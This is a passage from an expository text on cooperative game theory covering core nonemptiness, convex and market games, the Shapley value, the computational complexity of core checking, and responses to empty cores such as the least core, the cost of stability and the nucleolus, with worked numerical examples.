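The program also combines pairs of old collections. With two players, one collection consists of {1} and {2}, and the other of {1, 2}. If player 3 joins both {1} and {2}, the first collection uses twice the time player 3 has, while the second uses none. Averaging the two uses exactly the time player 3 has and gives {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {1, 2}, each with weight one half. Laplace Mermoud and colleagues prove that these four operations generate every minimal balanced collection and nothing else.

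Researchers disagree about how useful the list is for testing a particular game. *The core of games on ordered structures and graphs* (2013) considers it impractical. The published version of the algorithm paper, *Minimal balanced collections and their application to core stability and other topics*, covers games of up to seven players and describes its tests as faster than methods based on linear programming. A ready-made list may well save time for someone testing many small games. But for a single seven-player game, the original linear programme has only 126 conditions, compared with more than 132 million on the list.

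A single collection is still a convenient way to prove that a core is empty, because it involves at most n coalitions and anyone can check the weights by hand. In some classes of games, checking one collection is enough to decide whether the core is empty. *Cores of 3-distant convex games* (2026) proves this for a class related to the convex games. The collection to check there consists of the n coalitions that leave out one player, each with weight 1/(n − 1). A game passes this test if the players' contributions to the grand coalition, v(N) − v(N without i), add up to at least v(N). In the three-player example, these contributions add up to 90 when M = 70, so the game passes. When M = 54, they are 24, 14 and 4, and the game fails because their total of 42 is less than 54.

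### Infinitely many players

With infinitely many players, the proof by ordinary linear programming no longer works, and the theorem needs an extra condition. An allocation assigns an amount μ(S) to every coalition S. It must be additive, so the union of two coalitions with no common member receives the sum of their amounts. It must also be bounded, meaning that one fixed limit applies to how much every coalition receives or pays. Balancedness still refers to finite collections of coalitions.

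Bartl and Pintér (2022), in *On Balanced Games with Infinitely Many Players*, prove that a game that is bounded below has a nonempty core exactly when it is balanced. A game is bounded below if there is a number L such that every coalition is worth at least L. An earlier theorem covered only games without negative worths. Games with finitely many players are always bounded below, because they have finitely many coalitions and therefore a smallest worth.

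*On the Nonemptiness of the Core* (Cornet and Pintér, 2026) gives a simple example of what can go wrong without it. The players are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and every coalition either is finite or leaves out only finitely many players. A finite coalition is worth the number of its members, and a coalition that leaves out k players is worth −k, so the grand coalition is worth 0. Since v is additive, every balanced collection yields exactly 0, so the game is balanced.

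The worths of any coalition and of the players outside it add up to 0, the total to be divided, so each group must receive exactly its worth. A finite coalition of n players must therefore get n, and these payments have no upper limit. Since allocations must be bounded, the core is empty. If unbounded allocations were allowed, the game would have a core, but every player would receive 1 out of a total of 0, which is hard to regard as a division.

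In this example the worths have no upper limit either. Bartl and Pintér had already constructed a balanced game with an empty core in which no coalition is worth more than 1.5, so the lack of a lower bound can cause the problem by itself. In their game, player 1 must receive exactly 1 and every later player n at least 1/n, and the sum ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit.

A lower bound prevents this. If every coalition must receive at least L, the players outside it can receive at most v(N) − L, so all payments stay within fixed limits. For any finite set of coalitions, one can merge players who belong to exactly the same coalitions into a single player, and the finite theorem provides payments that satisfy all the coalitions in the set. Because these payments stay within the same limits however many coalitions one adds, a compactness argument shows that some allocation satisfies every coalition.

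Even then, the allocation may look strange. *The κ-core and the κ-balancedness of TU games* (Bartl and Pintér, 2023) considers a game in which every finite coalition is worth 0 and every coalition that leaves out only finitely many players is worth 1. Its only core allocation gives each player nothing but all of them together 1. Countable additivity rules this out by requiring that the amounts received by an infinite sequence of disjoint coalitions sum to the amount received by their union. Under this requirement, the core of the game is empty, although the game is balanced.

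A stronger version of balancedness detects the problem. If the grand coalition and the coalition of all players from number k onwards each have weight 1, then fewer players are counted twice as k grows, and the second coalition's share under any countably additive allocation shrinks to zero. But the two worths still add up to 2, while v(N) is 1. Bartl and Pintér include such limits in the definition of balancedness, which gives an exact test for cores of this kind.

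### A proof from asset pricing

Cornet and Pintér derive the theorem for infinite games from a result in finance. They treat players as possible states tomorrow and coalitions as events. An asset that pays 1 if an event occurs has a price today, and one can price more complicated assets by breaking them into layers. For example, an asset that pays 5 in state 1 and 3 in state 2 consists of three units of an asset that pays 1 in both states and two units of an asset that pays 1 only in state 1.

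We can apply this to the core by setting the price of the event S at v(N) minus the worth of the players outside S, which is the most that S could receive if the outsiders got only their worth. In the three-player example with M = 54, the assets that pay 1 in states 1, 2 and 3 respectively cost 24, 14 and 4. Someone could buy all three for 42 and sell an asset that pays 1 in every state for 54. The payments would cancel out in every state, and the trader would keep a riskless profit of 12, known as arbitrage.

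The finance theorem states that, under a boundedness condition, prices allow no arbitrage exactly when there is a consistent set of values, which add up across assets and never exceed market prices. In the translation to games, these values form a core allocation, and a balanced game is one whose prices allow no arbitrage. With M = 70, for example, the three assets cost 40, 30 and 20, and the core vector (30, 25, 15) values each of them below its price.

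The proof recovers a theorem that Bartl and Pintér had already established for games bounded below, so it doesn't identify any new games with a core. It needs weaker assumptions than an earlier derivation by Cornet, about both the worths and the collection of coalitions. Its main contribution is probably the connection between games and markets with frictions, since results about prices in those markets may now carry over to games.

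### Scarf's theorem for games without side payments

When players cannot make side payments, each coalition S has a set V(S) of achievable payoff vectors instead of a single worth, so adding up worths no longer makes sense. In 1967 Herbert Scarf defined balancedness without such sums. A game with non-transferable utility (an NTU game) is balanced if, for every balanced collection, the grand coalition can achieve a payoff vector x whenever each coalition in the collection can give its members their payoffs in x. Scarf proved that every balanced NTU game has a nonempty core, under mild conditions on the sets V(S).

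A TU game that is balanced in the earlier sense also meets Scarf's condition. Suppose x(S) ≤ v(S) for every coalition S in a balanced collection with weights λ(S). Then x(N) = Σ λ(S)x(S) ≤ Σ λ(S)v(S) ≤ v(N), so the grand coalition can achieve x.

Ruling out side payments can make an empty core nonempty. In an example from Kaneko and Wooders, three voters choose by majority between two policies. One is worth 10 each to voters 1 and 2, and the other is worth 15 to voter 3. If the voters can pay one another, the pair {1, 2} is worth 20, each of the other pairs 15, and all three together 20. Half the sum of the pairs' worths is 25, which is more than the 20 available to all three, so the core is empty. If vote-buying is illegal, the first policy is stable, because it gives voters 1 and 2 the most they can get and any majority includes at least one of them.

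Scarf's condition is sufficient for a nonempty core, but Billera showed in 1970 that it is not necessary, according to *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities* (2025). Suppose a player alone gets 0, any pair can give each of its members 1, and the only further option open to all three players is (2, 2, 0). Every pair can give its members their payoffs in (1, 1, 1), but the grand coalition cannot achieve that vector, so the game is not balanced. Yet (2, 2, 0) is in the core, because every pair includes player 1 or player 2, who would get less than 2 by deviating.

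Shapley's *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments* (1972) proves Scarf's theorem as Scarf did, with an algorithm that follows a path to a solution. Shapley also derived the theorem from a topological result about sets that cover a space. The oldest result of this type, the Knaster–Kuratowski–Mazurkiewicz lemma, can be stated for a triangle covered by three closed sets, one for each corner. If each corner lies in its own set and each side lies in the union of the sets for its two ends, some point belongs to all three sets.

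Bludov (2026), in *Linear Duality and Its Nonlinear Extension via Topological Covering Theorems*, uses a relative of this lemma to prove both Scarf's theorem and linear-programming duality. For any fixed differences between the players' payments, we can raise all the payments equally until no coalition can do better on its own. In the example with pairs worth 50, 40 and 30, equal payments must rise to 25 each, and {1, 2} is the last coalition to be satisfied. If player 1 gets 10 more than player 2, who gets 10 more than player 3, the process stops at (30, 20, 10), where all three pairs are satisfied at the same time.

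Each coalition's set contains the patterns of differences at which it is among the last to be satisfied. These sets cover all possible patterns, so the covering theorem guarantees a pattern at which the last coalitions include a balanced collection. In a TU game, this collection and its weights are the tight coalitions and weights used in the duality proof. In an NTU game, each coalition in the collection can provide its members' payments but cannot give all of them more. If the game is balanced, the grand coalition can then provide everyone's payments, so they are in the core.

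Bludov's theorem thus uses one argument for both linear conditions and the curved limits of NTU games, and it doesn't require the sets V(S) to be convex. It also shows that one needs to check Scarf's condition only for balanced weights with at most n positive entries. It doesn't extend Scarf's theorem to new games, and, unlike the path-following proofs, it gives no procedure for finding a core outcome.

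## Families of games with a core, and the cost of checking

The Bondareva–Shapley theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a game to have a nonempty core, but the condition has to be checked for each new game. In some families of games the core is never empty, and the reason for this often gives a quick way to find a stable division.

### Convex games

A game is convex if a player adds at least as much to a large coalition as to any smaller coalition inside it. Formally, whenever T contains S and player i belongs to neither,

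v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ≥ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

Oyama (2023), in *Cores of Convex Games*, proves that this is equivalent to

v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) for all S and T.

When S and T have no common member, the second condition is superadditivity, so every convex game is superadditive.

The example in which the pairs earn 50, 40 and 30 is convex for M = 90, because no player adds less to a pair than to either of its members. Player 1 adds 50 to player 2, 40 to player 3, and 60 to the two together. Player 2 adds 50 to player 1, 30 to player 3, and 50 to both. Player 3 adds 40 to player 1, 30 to player 2, and 40 to both. With M = 70, player 2 adds 50 to player 1 but only 30 to the pair {1, 3}, so the game is not convex, although it has a core.

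*A Linear Programming Approach to Estimate the Core in Cooperative Games* (Camacho, Gonçalves-Dosantos and Sánchez-Soriano, 2025) uses a convex game about museums. A coalition of museums is worth the number of visitors who go only to museums in that coalition. A museum that joins a coalition adds the visitors who go to it and otherwise only to museums already in the coalition. The game is convex because the museum adds at least as many visitors when it joins a larger coalition containing the first.

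### Marginal vectors

Suppose the players enter a room one at a time, and each receives the amount they add to the worth of the group inside. These payoffs form the marginal vector for that order. With M = 90 and the order 1, 2, 3, player 1 gets 0, player 2 gets 50 and player 3 gets 90 − 50 = 40.

| Order of arrival | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 50 | 40 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 50 | 40 |
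| 2, 1, 3 | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Average | 35 | 30 | 25 |

Shapley proved in 1971 that all marginal vectors of a convex game are in the core. If only the members of a coalition S enter, in the same order as before, each joins a group no larger than before and so, by convexity, adds no more. These contributions add up to v(S), so the original payments to S total at least v(S).

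Each marginal vector is also a corner of the core, meaning a core vector that is not the average of two others. The first player to arrive receives their own worth, the first two together receive the worth of their pair, and so on. If the marginal vector were the average of two other core vectors, each of these groups would receive exactly its worth in both, since no core vector gives a group less. These equations determine every player's payoff, so both vectors would equal the marginal vector.

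A convex game has no other corners. Oyama proves this by looking at the tight coalitions, those that receive exactly their worth at a given corner x. If S and T are tight, then

v(S) + v(T) = x(S) + x(T) = x(S ∪ T) + x(S ∩ T) ≥ v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T).

All these quantities must be equal, so S ∪ T and S ∩ T are also tight. We can now build the longest possible sequence of tight coalitions from the empty set to N, each strictly containing the one before. If the sequence adds one player at a time, x is the marginal vector for the order in which the players are added.

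Suppose instead that two players, i and j, enter in the same step. If a tight coalition contained only one of them, we could combine it with the neighbouring coalitions in the sequence to get a tight coalition that fits between those neighbours, and the sequence would not be the longest. So every tight coalition contains both players or neither. Starting from x, a small payment from i to j gives one core vector, and the same payment from j to i gives another. Since x is the midpoint of these two vectors, it is not a corner.

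The core for M = 90 is therefore a pentagon whose corners are the five different vectors in the table. The core of a convex game with n players can have up to n! corners, one for each order of the players.

Ichiishi proved a converse in 1981, showing that a game is convex if all its marginal vectors are in the core. For any S and T, let the members of S ∩ T arrive first, then the rest of S, then the rest of T. The members of T receive v(S ∩ T) + v(S ∪ T) − v(S) in total. If the marginal vector for this order is in the core, that total is at least v(T), which is the condition for convexity. When a game isn't convex, some marginal vectors may still be in the core. With M = 70, the vector (40, 30, 0) is in the core, but (0, 50, 20) is not, because players 1 and 3 receive 20 in total and could earn 40 together.

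### The Shapley value

The Shapley value is the average of the marginal vectors over all n! orders. It gives player i

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over all sets S of other players, including the empty set. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i when all orders are equally likely. For M = 90 the value is (35, 30, 25). In the museum game it divides each visitor equally among the museums that the visitor goes to.

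The Shapley value is the average of the marginal vectors. In a convex game these vectors are all in the core, and because the core is a convex set, their average is too. In other games the Shapley value may lie outside the core. With M = 70 it is about (28.3, 23.3, 18.3), which is in the core. With M = 54 it is (23, 18, 13), and players 1 and 2 would do better on their own, but no division could prevent a deviation in that game. The glove market does have a core, yet its Shapley value is still unstable. The owner of the left glove gets 2/3 and each owner of a right glove gets 1/6, so either matched pair receives 5/6 and could earn 1. One can see the value as a way to reward contributions rather than to prevent deviations, and it gives the owners of right gloves something for the trades they make possible.

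### Games that are almost convex

Convexity is easily lost, for example when every group of two or more players must pay a fixed cost to communicate. The first two members incur the whole cost and later members add nothing to it, so two players may earn less together than apart even if the game was convex before.

*Cores of 3-distant convex games* studies games in which the convexity inequality v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) can fail only when S and T differ by the exchange of one player for another. It must hold whenever at least three players belong to exactly one of S and T. Equivalently, a player's contribution may fall when the coalition grows by one member, but not when it grows by two or more.

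In one of the paper's applications, eight equally able workers produce a good that needs two complementary tasks, such as mining iron ore and mining coal. A single worker produces nothing. The second adds 1 unit, the third about 0.74 and the fourth about 1.29. Later contributions also alternate between smaller and larger, because an odd number of workers leaves the tasks unbalanced. The game is 3-distant convex but not convex. In another application, firms merge to lower their costs. With four firms and a unit cost of 2, the game is convex if merging lowers the cost by at most 0.80, and 3-distant convex if it lowers the cost by at most 1.68.

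If v(N) is at least what the players earn separately, such a game has a core exactly when it passes the single test from the previous section, that the players' contributions to the grand coalition total at least v(N). The working-time interpretation of balanced weights helps explain why this test is enough. If S and T each operate for an hour, S ∪ T and S ∩ T could operate instead without changing any player's hours. In a convex game, this exchange never lowers total earnings, and repeating it eventually leaves only the grand coalition. In a 3-distant convex game, some exchanges may lower earnings, but those that don't are enough to eliminate every coalition missing more than one player. The test comes from the coalitions that remain, which are the grand coalition and those missing one player.

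Marginal vectors no longer reliably give a core vector. If each pair earns 2 and all three players together earn 3, the only core vector is (1, 1, 1), while every marginal vector gives the players 0, 2 and 1 in some order. The paper therefore provides an algorithm that starts from a marginal vector and corrects it. For M = 70 and the order 1, 2, 3, the marginal vector is (0, 50, 20). Player 2 adds only 30 to the grand coalition and so receives 20 too much. The algorithm moves this 20 to player 1, who is below the limit of 40, and obtains the core vector (20, 30, 20). A separate rule covers cases where the game among the players who have arrived so far has an empty core. The number of steps grows only with the square of the number of players.

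### Markets

Many games with a core aren't convex, even approximately. Shapley and Shubik (1968), in *On Market Games*, consider traders who each start with a bundle of divisible goods and value both the goods and money. A coalition's worth is the largest total utility its members can reach by redistributing their goods among themselves. Each trader's utility is concave, so the utility of an average of several bundles is at least the average of their utilities.

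Every such market game has a core. Suppose that the traders divide their time among several coalitions, and let each coalition plan the best distribution of its own goods. Give each trader the average of the bundles that these plans assign to them, weighted by the time spent in each coalition. These averages add up to exactly the goods that all the traders own, so the grand coalition can carry out this distribution. By concavity, the traders' total utility is at least the weighted sum of the coalitions' worths, so the game is balanced.

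Shapley and Shubik also give a proof using prices. At suitable prices, the traders together want to buy exactly the available goods, and their resulting utilities, net of payments, form a core vector. A coalition that left could give its members only bundles they could also have bought at those prices, so it could not make them all better off.

Any group of traders in a market forms a smaller market, so a market game is totally balanced, meaning that the game and every smaller game among a group of its players have a core. A balanced game need not be totally balanced. In one four-player game, any two of players 1, 2 and 3 can earn 1, pairs that include player 4 earn nothing, any three players earn 1, and all four earn 2. The payoff vector (½, ½, ½, ½) is in the core, but removing player 4 leaves the three-player majority game, which has no core.

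They also proved the converse, that every totally balanced game is a market game. In the market they construct, each player's time is a good and all traders have the same utility function. The utility of a bundle of time is the most that can be earned by dividing it among the coalitions' activities. A group of traders can then earn at least its original worth, and it earns more only if some division of time among smaller coalitions is more profitable. In the three-player example with M = 54, the market raises the total from 54 to 60. In a totally balanced game, no group gains from dividing its time, so each group's worth in the market equals its original worth. Convex games are totally balanced, and therefore market games, because every smaller game within a convex game is also convex.

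### Houses, buyers and prices

In an assignment game, each seller has one indivisible item, such as a house, and each buyer wants at most one. If seller i values their item at cᵢ and buyer j values it at hᵢⱼ, their potential gain from trade aᵢⱼ is hᵢⱼ − cᵢ, or 0 if that is negative. A coalition is worth the largest total gain from matching its sellers with its buyers. Shapley and Shubik give the following example, in thousands of dollars.

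| House | Value to seller | Value to buyer 1 | Value to buyer 2 | Value to buyer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 23 | 26 | 20 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 | 24 | 21 |
| 3 | 19 | 21 | 22 | 17 |

In the best plan, buyer 2 buys house 1, buyer 3 buys house 2 and buyer 1 buys house 3, for a total gain of 8 + 6 + 2 = 16.

Let uᵢ be the profit of seller i and wⱼ the profit of buyer j. The linear programme for the best matching has a dual, which is to

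minimise Σ uᵢ + Σ wⱼ subject to uᵢ + wⱼ ≥ aᵢⱼ for every seller and buyer,

with no negative profits. Solutions of this dual are exactly the core vectors. A larger coalition earns its worth through separate sales, so it cannot gain if no pair can. With three sellers and three buyers, the core therefore needs only nine conditions for pairs, together with the conditions for single players and the total. The matching programme in principle allows a seller to sell fractions of a house, but it always has a best solution without fractions. Duality then makes the smallest total profit equal to the value of the best matching, so the core is never empty.

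A seller earns profit uᵢ by selling at price cᵢ + uᵢ. In the example, prices of 22, 20.5 and 19 correspond to a core vector. Buyer 1 would gain 1 from house 1, 1.5 from house 2 and 2 from house 3, so this buyer chooses house 3 without consulting anyone. The other two buyers also choose the houses in the best plan. Each core vector corresponds to a set of prices that matches supply and demand, and each such set of prices gives a core vector.

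The lowest core prices are 21, 20 and 19, and the highest are 23, 21 and 20. All sellers do best at the highest prices and all buyers at the lowest. More generally, if two lists of prices both give core vectors, taking the higher of the two prices for each house gives another core vector. Sellers therefore agree on which core vector is best, although their interests conflict with the buyers'.

Assignment games are usually not convex, because players on the same side can replace one another. For example, the owner of a second right glove adds 1 to the value of a coalition with only a left glove, but nothing to one that already has a pair. The core conditions also do little to protect individuals, because a seller can earn nothing without a buyer. Vazirani (2024, *Equitable Core Imputations via a New Adaptation of The Primal-Dual Framework*) argues that an arbitrary core vector does not guarantee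 fairness to individual agents, and proposes criteria for choosing a better one.

### Players with a veto

In a simple game, every coalition either wins and is worth 1, or loses and is worth 0. The grand coalition wins, and a winning coalition still wins if others join it. A player has a veto if no coalition can win without that player.

A simple game has a core exactly when at least one player has a veto. If player i has a veto, every winning coalition includes i, so we can give i the whole prize and every winning coalition receives 1. If nobody has a veto, every division fails for the same reason as in the three-player majority game, because some coalition can win without a player who receives a positive amount. By the same argument, when there are players with a veto, the core consists of all the ways to divide the whole prize among them.

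Kalai's parliament, with parties of 12, 38 and 49 votes, has no veto player when a law needs 50 votes. If the requirement rises to 60, the two smaller parties can no longer pass a law together, and the only core outcome gives the largest party the whole prize, so the game is the same as the glove market. At 80 votes, each of the two larger parties has a veto, and the core contains every division of the prize between them.

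### Why checking is hard in general

Outside such families, testing whether a payoff vector is in the core means searching for a coalition with a beneficial deviation. A game with n players has 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions. A computer that checks a billion per second would need about 13 days to check them all for 50 players, and more than 36 years for 60.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of the input's length. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof checkable in polynomial time, and coNP contains those for which every "no" has such a proof. The hardest questions in NP are called NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give one for every question in NP, but most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists.

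If the input lists the worth of every coalition, checking them all takes time polynomial in the input size, but only because the list is exponentially long in the number of players. It is more useful to ask how hard the core is when the game has a short description. Deciding whether a payoff vector is in the core is then a typical coNP question, as long as worths can be computed quickly. Naming one coalition that can do better proves that the vector is not in the core, but it is much less clear what would count as a short proof that no such coalition exists.

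### Games on weighted graphs

Deng and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, describe a game by a graph whose nodes are the players and whose weighted edges connect some pairs of them. A weight may be negative, for example if two people work badly together. A coalition's worth is the total weight of the edges between its members, so describing a game with 50 players takes at most 1,225 numbers.

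The Shapley value is easy to compute because it splits each edge's weight equally between the two players at its ends. A coalition S then receives v(S) plus half the total weight of the edges between S and the other players, which form a cut. If no cut has negative total weight, every coalition receives at least its worth, so the Shapley value is in the core.

The core is empty if some cut is negative, meaning that the edges between a coalition S and the other players have a negative total weight. A core allocation must give S at least v(S) and the other players at least v(N∖S), but these two worths then add up to more than v(N). For instance, if the edge between players 1 and 2 has weight 6, the edge between 1 and 3 has weight 2, and the edge between 2 and 3 has weight −4, all three players together earn 4, while players 1 and 2 can earn 6 without player 3, who earns 0 alone.

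When no weight is negative, the game is convex and has a core. When the weights have mixed signs, checking for a core means looking for a negative cut, which is an NP-complete problem. Drange derives this in *Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts* from the known difficulty of dividing a graph into two parts so that the edges between them have the largest possible total weight. Deciding whether the core is empty is therefore NP-complete. So is deciding whether a given payoff vector lies outside the core, even when that vector is the Shapley value, which is easy to compute.

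### Lists of useful coalitions

Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of Determining Nonemptiness of the Core*, use a description that works for any superadditive game. It lists only the coalitions whose members earn more together than they could by splitting into smaller groups. Any other coalition is worth the most it can earn by splitting into listed ones. For example, if companies in different cities gain nothing from merging, the description can omit the merged group's worth.

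With this description, checking whether a feasible payoff vector is in the core is easy, because only the listed coalitions need to be checked. If an unlisted coalition has a beneficial deviation, at least one of the listed coalitions into which it splits also receives less than its worth. Deciding whether the core is nonempty, however, is NP-complete.

The proof starts from the known hard problem of deciding, given 3m players and a list of possible teams of three, whether m of these teams can include every player exactly once. Let P be the set of these players, and let each team be worth 3. Add two more players, a and b, and let each of the coalitions P ∪ {a}, P ∪ {b} and {a, b} be worth 6m. These three coalitions form a balanced collection with weights of one half, so the core is nonempty only if the grand coalition earns at least 9m. If m teams can cover P, they earn 3m, and a and b earn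 another 6m. Giving 1 to each member of P and 3m to each of a and b is then stable. If the teams cannot cover P, the grand coalition earns less than 9m and the core is empty.

The hard part here is computing what the grand coalition can earn. If the input also states v(N), a linear programme with one condition for each listed coalition finds a core vector, or shows that none exists, in polynomial time. In graph games, by contrast, v(N) is a simple sum, and the hard part is finding a coalition that would leave. The difficulty of computing the core therefore depends on how the game is described.

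### The shape of the core

Researchers have recently looked for larger families of games whose cores have short descriptions. In *Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games*, Tiwary (2026) writes each coalition's worth as a sum of dividends. A coalition's dividend is its worth minus the dividends of all smaller coalitions within it. In the three-player example with M = 90, the pairs have dividends of 50, 40 and 30, and the grand coalition has a dividend of −30. A game is k-additive if every coalition with more than k members has a dividend of zero. Graph games are 2-additive, with the edge weights as dividends, and the museum game is k-additive if nobody visits more than k museums.

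Even then, the core can have an enormous number of sides and corners. But a complicated shape can be the projection of a simpler one in a higher dimension. If no coalition of two or more players has a negative dividend, the core contains exactly the payoff vectors that result from dividing each dividend among the members of its coalition. In the museum game, the museums can divide each visitor's contribution in any proportions, and every core vector arises in this way. A linear programme with a variable for each share can then test whether a payoff vector is in the core or find the best core vector for a particular player. For fixed k, the programme's size grows at most in proportion to nᵏ, roughly the length of the game's description.

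Tiwary extends this to some games with negative dividends, including all convex 3-additive games, such as the example with M = 90. Every core vector of that game comes from dividing 20 between players 1 and 2, 10 between players 1 and 3, and the remaining 60 among all three players so that nobody gets more than 30 of it. At the corner (0, 50, 40), for instance, player 2 gets the 20, player 3 gets the 10, and each of them gets 30 of the 60.

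Checking that a game is convex can be harder than finding a core vector once convexity is known. For k ≥ 4, convex k-additive games do not all have short, checkable proofs of convexity unless NP = coNP. But if a game is known to be convex, computing a single marginal vector gives a core vector.

### Estimating the core

When no helpful structure is available, one can approximate the core. The method of Camacho and colleagues repeatedly chooses a random direction and uses linear programming to find the core vector furthest in that direction, which is a corner of the core. The estimate consists of all averages of the corners found so far. It lies entirely inside the core, so it contains no unstable divisions, though it may leave out stable ones near the edge. Methods that check only a random sample of coalitions can mistake unstable divisions for stable ones.

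For a convex game with eight players, whose core has 1,405 corners, linear programmes in 1,000 random directions found about 540 corners on average and took about two seconds. Those corners covered 97% of the core's volume. A non-convex game with ten players was harder, although its core has only 20 corners. In that game, 1,000 directions recovered about 60% of the volume, and 10,000 were needed to recover more than 96%.

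Camacho and colleagues describe the procedure as polynomial in the number of runs, but each linear programme still contains a condition for every coalition. Their largest test, with 13 players, has about 8,000 conditions, while a game with 30 players would have more than a billion. The method therefore greatly reduces the computation needed to map the core of a moderately small game, where listing every corner would take too long, but the work of checking all coalitions still grows exponentially with the number of players.

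## What to do when the core is empty

In the three-player example with M = 54, the core is empty because the players have 6 less than they need to satisfy every pair. Game theorists have mainly responded to empty cores by adding a cost of leaving, adding money from outside, or looking for the division that makes the largest gains from leaving as small as possible.

### A cost of leaving

A coalition that breaks away may have to hire lawyers, find new premises or spend time organising itself. Let ε be the cost of doing so. A division of v(N) is in the ε-core if

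x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε for every coalition S other than N.

No excess is then larger than ε, so no coalition gains once it has paid the cost. Shapley and Shubik introduced the idea in *Quasi-Cores in a Monetary Economy with Nonconvex Preferences* (1966), which studies exchange economies without the usual convexity assumption. The paper shows that if there are enough traders, such an economy still has an outcome that no coalition can profitably upset.

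The least core is the ε-core for the smallest ε at which it is nonempty. With M = 54, adding the conditions for the three pairs gives 108 ≥ 120 − 3ε, so ε must be at least 4. At ε = 4 the two sides are equal, so each pair receives exactly 4 less than its worth, which gives 46, 36 and 26. Player 3 therefore gets 54 − 46 = 8, player 2 gets 54 − 36 = 18, and player 1 gets 54 − 26 = 28. The least core contains only (28, 18, 8).

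### A payment from outside

In *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games*, Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2009) consider an outside party that offers the players a payment if they all work together. The cost of stability is the smallest payment that makes the core non-empty. When the core is empty without the payment, this cost is K − v(N), where K is the smallest total that satisfies every coalition. Here K = 60, so the cost of stability is 6, and the only stable division of the 60 is (30, 20, 10).

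*Bounds on the Cost of Stabilizing a Cooperative Game* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2018) describes three hospitals that need X-ray machines. A machine that serves two hospitals costs 5 million dollars, and one that serves all three costs 9 million. However the three share the 9 million, some pair pays at least 6 million and would rather buy the smaller machine. If the mayor contributes 1.5 million, each hospital can pay 2.5 million, and no pair can save by leaving.

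The mayor contributes more than the hospitals save by cooperating. The large machine saves them only 1 million, because without it they would buy two small ones for 10 million. Likewise, with M = 54 the outsider pays 6 to keep player 3 in a group where player 3 adds only 4. The subsidy isn't necessarily wasteful, since the players keep the money. But a sponsor who could recover only the extra earnings would not pay it, so the sponsor must have some other reason to want cooperation, which a mayor may well have but a private investor probably would not.

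The players could also raise the money themselves. Bejan and Gómez, who independently proposed a similar model in 2009, finance the payment by taxing the participants. In the example, an authority could tax each player 2 and return the 6 only if all three stay together. If players 1 and 2 left, they would keep 46 of their 50, the same total they get under (28, 18, 8). This works only if the authority can tax players who have left.

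### Per coalition, per member or in proportion

The tax of 2 per player leads to the same division as the cost of 4 per coalition because only the pairs matter here, and they all have two members. In larger games it matters how the cost depends on the size of the coalition. Shapley and Shubik also defined a weak ε-core, in which a coalition pays ε for each member:

x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε|S| for every coalition S other than N.

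When the core is empty, the cost of stability is n times the smallest ε at which the weak ε-core is nonempty. If a subsidy Δ makes the payments stable, it can be taken back from the players in equal parts. Each player then loses Δ/n, so no coalition falls short by more than Δ/n per member. Conversely, adding ε to each player's payoff in a weak ε-core allocation satisfies every coalition and requires a subsidy of nε. *Approximate Stability of Subadditive Games and Traveling Salesman Games* (Besson Niebles, Bouveret and colleagues, 2025) gives this proof for games in which players share costs. In the example, the smallest ε is 2, so the cost of stability is 3 × 2 = 6.

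The two measures can differ greatly, as in the chess game, where each pair that plays receives 1 dollar. With 101 people, a subsidy of 50 cents is enough to pay everyone 50 cents. Without the subsidy, the cost of leaving needed for stability is about half a cent per member, but almost 50 cents per coalition, because 100 of the people could leave the other one out and gain almost 50 cents in total. If leaving took each of them even a cent's worth of effort, they would stay.

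The right measure depends on the situation. A contract penalty or the price of a new building falls on the coalition as a whole, while the cost of moving house falls on each member. For large groups the per-member measure seems more realistic, since a hundred people are harder to organise than two.

A third possibility is to measure the shortfall as a proportion of the coalition's worth. With M = 54, the players can give every pair 90% of its worth but no more, and only the division (27, 18, 9) does so. These are the subsidised payoffs (30, 20, 10) reduced by a tenth. *Coalition Games on Interaction Graphs* (2015) shows more generally that the proportional least core is equivalent to the relative cost of stability, which is the ratio of K to v(N), here 60/54.

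### The nucleolus

*The nucleolus of a characteristic function game* (Schmeidler, 1969) introduced the nucleolus, a solution that selects a single division whether or not the core is empty. The nucleolus is the imputation that makes the largest excess among coalitions other than N as small as possible, then, among imputations that tie, makes the second largest as small as possible, and so on.

A sequence of linear programmes finds it. The first is to

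minimise ε subject to v(S) − x(S) ≤ ε for every coalition S other than N,

where x must be an imputation. Some coalitions receive the same total in every solution. The second programme keeps the solutions of the first and minimises the largest excess among the coalitions whose totals can still vary. The process continues until only one vector remains.

For M = 70, adding the conditions for the pairs gives 120 − 140 ≤ 3ε, so ε is at least −6⅔. A negative ε means that every coalition receives more than it could earn alone. At this value each pair receives 6⅔ more than its worth, so the payoffs are about (33.3, 23.3, 13.3). This is the only solution, so the first programme is enough to find the nucleolus. It is also enough for M = 54, where the nucleolus is (28, 18, 8).

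If the three players earned 120 together, finding the nucleolus would take a second programme. The excesses of {1, 2} and {3} would always add up to 50 − 120 = −70, so the larger would be at least −35. The first programme reaches −35 by setting x₃ = 35, which leaves 85 for players 1 and 2, and x₁ can be anything from 40 to 50. Among the remaining coalitions, the largest excess is either that of {1, 3}, which is 5 − x₁, or that of {2}, which is −x₂. The second programme makes these equal by setting x₁ = 45 and x₂ = 40. The nucleolus is therefore (45, 40, 35).

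### Why it exists, is unique and lies in the core

A superadditive game always has at least one imputation, and its set of imputations is closed and bounded. Each programme minimises a continuous function on such a set, so each has a solution.

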